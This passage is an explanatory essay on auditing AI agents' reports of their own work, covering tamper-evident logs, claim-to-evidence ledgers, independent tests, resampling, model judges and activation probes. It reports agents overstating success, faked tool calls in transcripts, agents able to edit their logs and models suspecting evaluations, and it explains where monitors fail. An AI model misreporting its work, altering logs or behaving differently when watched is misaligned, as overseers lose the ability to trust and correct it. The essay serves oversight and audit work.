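All of this depends on a log the agent can't alter. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. An agent that can run commands on the same computer may also be able to edit the file. METR's investigation of the OpenAI hacking incident found faked tool calls in transcripts, so the risk is real.

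One protection against log tampering is a hash chain. The logging software computes a code for each entry from the entry's contents, the previous entry's code and a secret key. If someone later changes an entry, its code no longer matches. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of five kinds of tampering, including changing, deleting and reordering entries, with 100 attempts at each. The chain revealed all 500 attempts. The logs had only ten entries each, and the attacker didn't have the key. An agent that could read the key could forge the codes.

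A hash chain protects only what the software recorded. Zhao distinguishes a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, from its completeness, meaning that it contains every event. Similarly, numbered pages in a birth register let an auditor detect a torn-out page, but not a birth that nobody wrote down.

An auditor needs a second log from another source to test completeness. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes having a process outside the harness's control record every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. A program then compares this log with the harness's own. Entries found only in the outside log were omitted from the harness's log, and entries found only in the harness's log were invented or rewritten.

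The comparison has to be automatic, because readers answered questions about the run no better after receiving the outside log. They mostly cited the agent's own remarks from the log, and those remarks aren't evidence of what the agent did.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Long transcripts are hard to use even when they are genuine. A claim-to-evidence ledger makes the comparison easier by listing each claim in a report beside the evidence for it. For the agent that was asked to fix a date fault, run the tests and update the manual, a ledger might look like this:

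| Claim in the report | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I fixed the date fault" | A test of the fault failed before the edit and passed after it | Supported |
| "All 212 tests pass" | All 212 passed, but the agent changed the code again afterward | Undecidable |
| "The manual is up to date" | No tool call opened the manual, and its text hasn't changed | Contradicted |

The auditor can settle the second claim by running the tests again. Without the ledger, the auditor might have found the successful test run and missed the later edit.

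*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a similar file for research, in which each claim has a status, a pointer to its evidence and a result that would refute it. One of its sample entries shows how such a file can mislead. The entry marks as "supported" the claim that a program converts papers into a new format "without information loss". But the claim counts as refuted only if accuracy on questions about the papers drops by more than 5 percent, so a conversion that lost a little information would pass even though it contradicts the claim.

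Who fills in the ledger also matters. An agent that fills in its own is recording its own work, as a nurse does when filling in the register. The pointers make the agent's claims easier to check, but someone still has to follow them.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) avoids this by building the ledger from the transcript. A program runs beside the agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results by fixed rules. A language model then groups these records into steps and adds links such as "this test checked that edit" or "this table supports that conclusion". A reviewer can follow the links from a claim in the report back to the original record.

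Kim and colleagues point out that these layers deserve different amounts of trust. The copied records show what the software captured, but the groups and links are a model's interpretation. If the model links a claim to a test of something else, a reviewer who looks only at the diagram will think the claim has support. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on two sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, one analyzing air-quality data and one changing a program, which is too few to show how often the links are wrong.

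In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) tested an agent on a related step, deciding whether evidence supports a claim. They gave the agent 2,335 claims, each with a packet of evidence. It chose the right relation between claim and evidence 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for the best method without an agent. The claims came from collections used to study fact-checking, on topics such as climate and science, so they weren't reports of an agent's own work.

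The system, which sent doubtful claims back to their author, returned 1,270 of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was contradictory, missing or mixed, and 295 of the 900 that had good support. Of the returned claims, 81 percent had a real problem, but so did 61 percent of the whole collection. In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, only about 21 percent of claims were unfaithful. At the same error rates, 1,000 such claims would produce about 186 correct returns and 259 false alarms, so a company that used this method on ordinary reports would spend more time on true claims than on false ones.

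### Testing the end state

An agent's report can agree with its transcript and still be wrong about the result. Yang and colleagues divided the 235 claims that overstated success into three slightly overlapping kinds. In 110, the agent had left part of the task unfinished. In 71, it promised that the program would behave a certain way under a condition the code didn't handle. In 56, it took an intermediate result, such as a successful build, as proof that the whole thing worked.

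In one session, a user wanted a web page to offer a drop-down list of domains. The agent changed a form and the code behind it, the program built successfully, and the agent reported "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. An auditor who checked only the tool calls would find the edits and the successful build but miss the text boxes, which are visible on the page.

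Looking at the page is a form of triangulation, because the evidence doesn't come from the agent's account. Automatic tests can do the same job on every task if someone other than the agent writes them, preferably before the work starts, and keeps them where the agent can't edit them. Tests the agent wrote are weaker evidence, just as pharmacy records are a weaker check on a clinic's register when the same clinic keeps both.

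The auditor should also run the tests before the agent begins, because a test that already passed can't show that the agent fixed anything. And it helps to save a copy of the end state as soon as the agent finishes, since a colleague who fixes the problem later would make a false report look true.

When an agent acts outside its own files, another organization's records can serve as the independent source. An agent may report sending 40 invoices when the mail server delivered 38. In Zhao's example, the mail server is useful because every external email must pass through it. The comparison would miss any messages the agent could send by another route.

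An auditor can learn little from the end state about work that doesn't change anything. A folder looks the same whether the agent read all 240 proofs or only one, so the auditor has to check the transcript. A failed test also doesn't make a report false if the agent disclosed the failure, so the auditor still has to read what the agent reported.

### Redoing the work or asking the customer

Some errors don't show up in either the transcript or the tests. An agent can open every document in a folder and still summarize them wrongly, or count 14 items on a list of 10. To catch these errors, an auditor can redo a random sample of the work and compare the results, which is the closest equivalent to visiting patients. In Zimbabwe, such visits exposed problems that a recount at the same clinics had missed.

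Those visits were hard to interpret partly because a person the auditor couldn't find might have moved away, given a false name, or been invented. Redoing an agent's work rarely leaves that kind of doubt if the auditor has the original folder and instructions. Exceptions include work on a website that has since changed and phone calls that nobody recorded.

A different result doesn't prove that the first one was wrong, though. If an agent finds three security problems in a program and the auditor finds four, the auditor's extra one may be a mistake. Some tasks also have several good answers. The auditor should therefore use the second attempt to find specific disagreements and settle each one from the evidence, because it is easier to decide whether a particular line of code contains a fault than whether two reviews are equally good.

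Paying people to redo an agent's work is expensive, so companies will be tempted to use another agent instead. This is reasonable for tasks with a clear answer, such as counting. It is riskier when the second agent runs on the same model, because both may make the same mistake and agree.

The auditor can also ask the person the work was for. A customer knows whether a refund arrived, and a colleague knows whether the meeting appeared in their calendar. But they can confirm only what they can see, and usually can't tell whether the agent read every document it summarized. Customers who don't reply create the same uncertainty as patients who can't be found. Contacting people may also reveal private business to someone else in their household or office.

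### Surprise checks and suspicious models

Auditors who visit a clinic have to arrive before the staff can prepare. An auditor of AI agents can often get the same benefit by choosing finished tasks at random and reading their transcripts, because the agent did the work under ordinary conditions, with no sign that anyone would check that particular task.

An auditor sometimes needs a task with a known answer, such as a folder with one unreadable file, to see whether the agent discloses the problem. The agent may notice that the task is artificial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

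If a model reports more honestly when it suspects a test, planted tasks will make false reports look rarer than they are. Auditors can make the model less likely to suspect a test by copying real tasks and changing one detail. They can also compare the rate of false reports in planted tasks with the rate in similar ordinary tasks. A much lower rate in the planted tasks would be a reason to distrust their results.

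### Checking the judge

If a model judge reads every transcript, its errors become the main weakness of the audit. In counter-verification, a different reviewer rechecks a sample of the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include reports the judge passed, because rechecking only flagged reports would reveal false alarms but not the false reports the judge missed.

Adding a second model as a judge helps less if it tends to miss the same false reports as the first. Two judges that each miss 20 percent of false reports would together miss only 4 percent if their errors were unrelated. If they made exactly the same errors, they would still miss 20 percent, and their perfect agreement would look reassuring. Confident wording has already misled several judges from different developers, so using a judge from another developer may not make the errors unrelated.

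An auditor can measure how often both judges miss the same false report by mixing in reports that are known to be false. If both judges pass 15 of 100 such reports, their agreement is weak evidence that a report of that kind is true. People should write or collect some of the false reports, because a model may not produce the kinds that models overlook.

AI companies also report on their own models, and outside groups have begun to check those reports. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because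 of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, like a counter-verifier who sees a district's summary sheets but not the clinics' registers. Even so, the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

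Anthropic could also have blocked the review or removed parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing, and that its comments led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but letting the audited company block publication is a poor way to set up an audit. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

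METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different part of the same report. Anthropic provided extensive unpublished data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still remove nonpublic information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR again agreed that the risk had been low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so we can't tell from them how much the extra data mattered.

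### Measuring activity inside the model

One method for checking agents' reports has no equivalent in a clinic. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which sometimes contain information that the model's output doesn't. Xu and colleagues trained a simple detector, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an agent's final report would claim success that its work didn't support.

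The agents ran on three small models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. They attempted the impossible tasks that Guo and colleagues had designed, with broken tools and missing files, and similar tasks that they could complete. Of the 3,210 usable runs, 940 ended in a false report and the rest in real success or an honest admission of failure.

For each run, the probe combines the numbers from one layer at three points: the first step, the last two or three steps before the report, and the report itself. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

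risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z is the compressed form of the combined list of numbers, w contains the weights and b is a constant. The calculation takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, so a company could run it at every step of a task.

The table compares the probe with the best score any model judge achieved. The first number in each cell is F1. The second measures how well the detector ranks false reports above honest ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The last column, calculated from the makeup of the full dataset, gives the scores of a rule that flags every impossible task.

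| Agent model | Best judge | Probe | Flagging every impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77, 0.84 | 0.79, 0.92 | 0.72, 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73, 0.83 | 0.80, 0.91 | 0.71, 0.82 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.70, 0.84 | 0.79, 0.93 | 0.64, 0.80 |

The last column matters because every false report came from an impossible task, while most of the honest ones came from tasks the agent could complete. A detector could therefore score fairly well by recognizing broken tools rather than dishonesty. The probe beats such a detector, but by less than it beats guessing. The fairest test would use only the impossible tasks and measure how well the probe separates false reports from honest admissions of failure.

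The probe also transfers poorly to some new kinds of task. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.498 on it, no better than guessing. With at most a few dozen labeled examples of web research, the score rose to 0.84. A company would therefore need labeled examples for each model and for many kinds of task.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe to prevent false reports. Whenever the risk rose above 0.5, the software prompted the agent to review what it had actually obtained and to disclose any failure or substitution. Averaged over two models and three sets of instructions, false reports fell from 57 to 16 percent. Xu and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a 40.6 percent reduction, but it is a drop of 40.6 percentage points, or about 71 percent of the original rate.

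Part of this improvement doesn't require a probe. With an instruction to report limitations honestly, the rate was 33 percent for Qwen3-8B and 38 percent for Gemma3-12B, compared with 81 and 58 percent under the usual instruction not to give up. Adding the probe lowered these rates to 10 and 14 percent.

In the detection test, between 22 and 27 percent of the probe's alarms were false. A false alarm might push an agent to withdraw a true claim about a task it had completed. The correction test can't show how often that would happen, because it included only impossible tasks, where admitting failure was always right.

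An outside auditor usually can't use a probe on a commercial model, because only the company that runs the model can see its internal activity. A probe also produces a risk score, which doesn't identify what is wrong with a report. Probes may be most useful for choosing which transcripts a person reads first.

### An invented audit of 1,000 reports

Suppose a company's agents file 1,000 reports in a month. A model judge compares every report with its transcript and finds 120 that the transcripts contradict. Auditors then choose 100 of the other 880 at random, redo the work and find that eight of those reports are false.

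Eight out of 100 is 8 percent, and 8 percent of 880 is about 70. The estimated total is therefore

120 + 0.08 × 880 ≈ 190 false reports

From the transcripts alone, the auditors would have estimated that 12 percent of reports were false. Redoing 100 tasks raised the estimate to 19 percent. Because they redid so few, the true share of false reports among the 880 could plausibly be anywhere from 4.1 to 15 percent. That would add between 36 and 132 false reports to the 120 found from the transcripts, for a total of 156 to 252.

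Checking the transcripts first makes the estimate more precise. If the auditors had redone 100 of the 1,000 tasks without that step, they would have expected to find about 19 false reports, giving a range of 125 to 278 for the total. To get a range as narrow as the one they got with the transcripts, they would have had to redo about 250 tasks. If each task takes half an hour, the judge saved them about 75 hours by sparing them the extra 150.

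The range accounts only for sampling error. It is valid only if all 120 contradictions the judge found are real and redoing a task always exposes a false report.

| Assumption | Estimated false reports |
|---|---|
| Both checks are always right | 190 |
| One in ten of the judge's contradictions is a false alarm | 178 |
| Redoing the work exposes only half of the false reports | 261 |
| Both of these errors occur | 249 |

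The auditors can test the first kind of error by rereading some of the 120 transcripts. The second is harder to measure, but they could have two people redo the same tasks separately and compare their findings.

The estimate also depends on choosing the 100 tasks at random. A company that wants to catch more false reports can redo suspicious tasks as well, as long as it keeps those results separate from the random sample.

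The audit identifies 128 false reports that the company can correct. About 62 other false reports remain among the 780 that passed the transcript check and nobody redid, so a report in that group still has about an 8 percent chance of being false.

Repeating the random sample each month matters most if the developer uses the judge's findings in training. Suppose the judge finds 60 contradictions the next month, half as many as before, but redoing 100 of the other 940 tasks reveals 14 false reports. The estimated total is then 60 + 0.14 × 940, or about 192. By that estimate, the number of false reports would have barely changed, and more of them would be ones the judge misses. With only 100 tasks redone, the range would be 140 to 268, so the company would need a larger sample to tell whether the training had helped.
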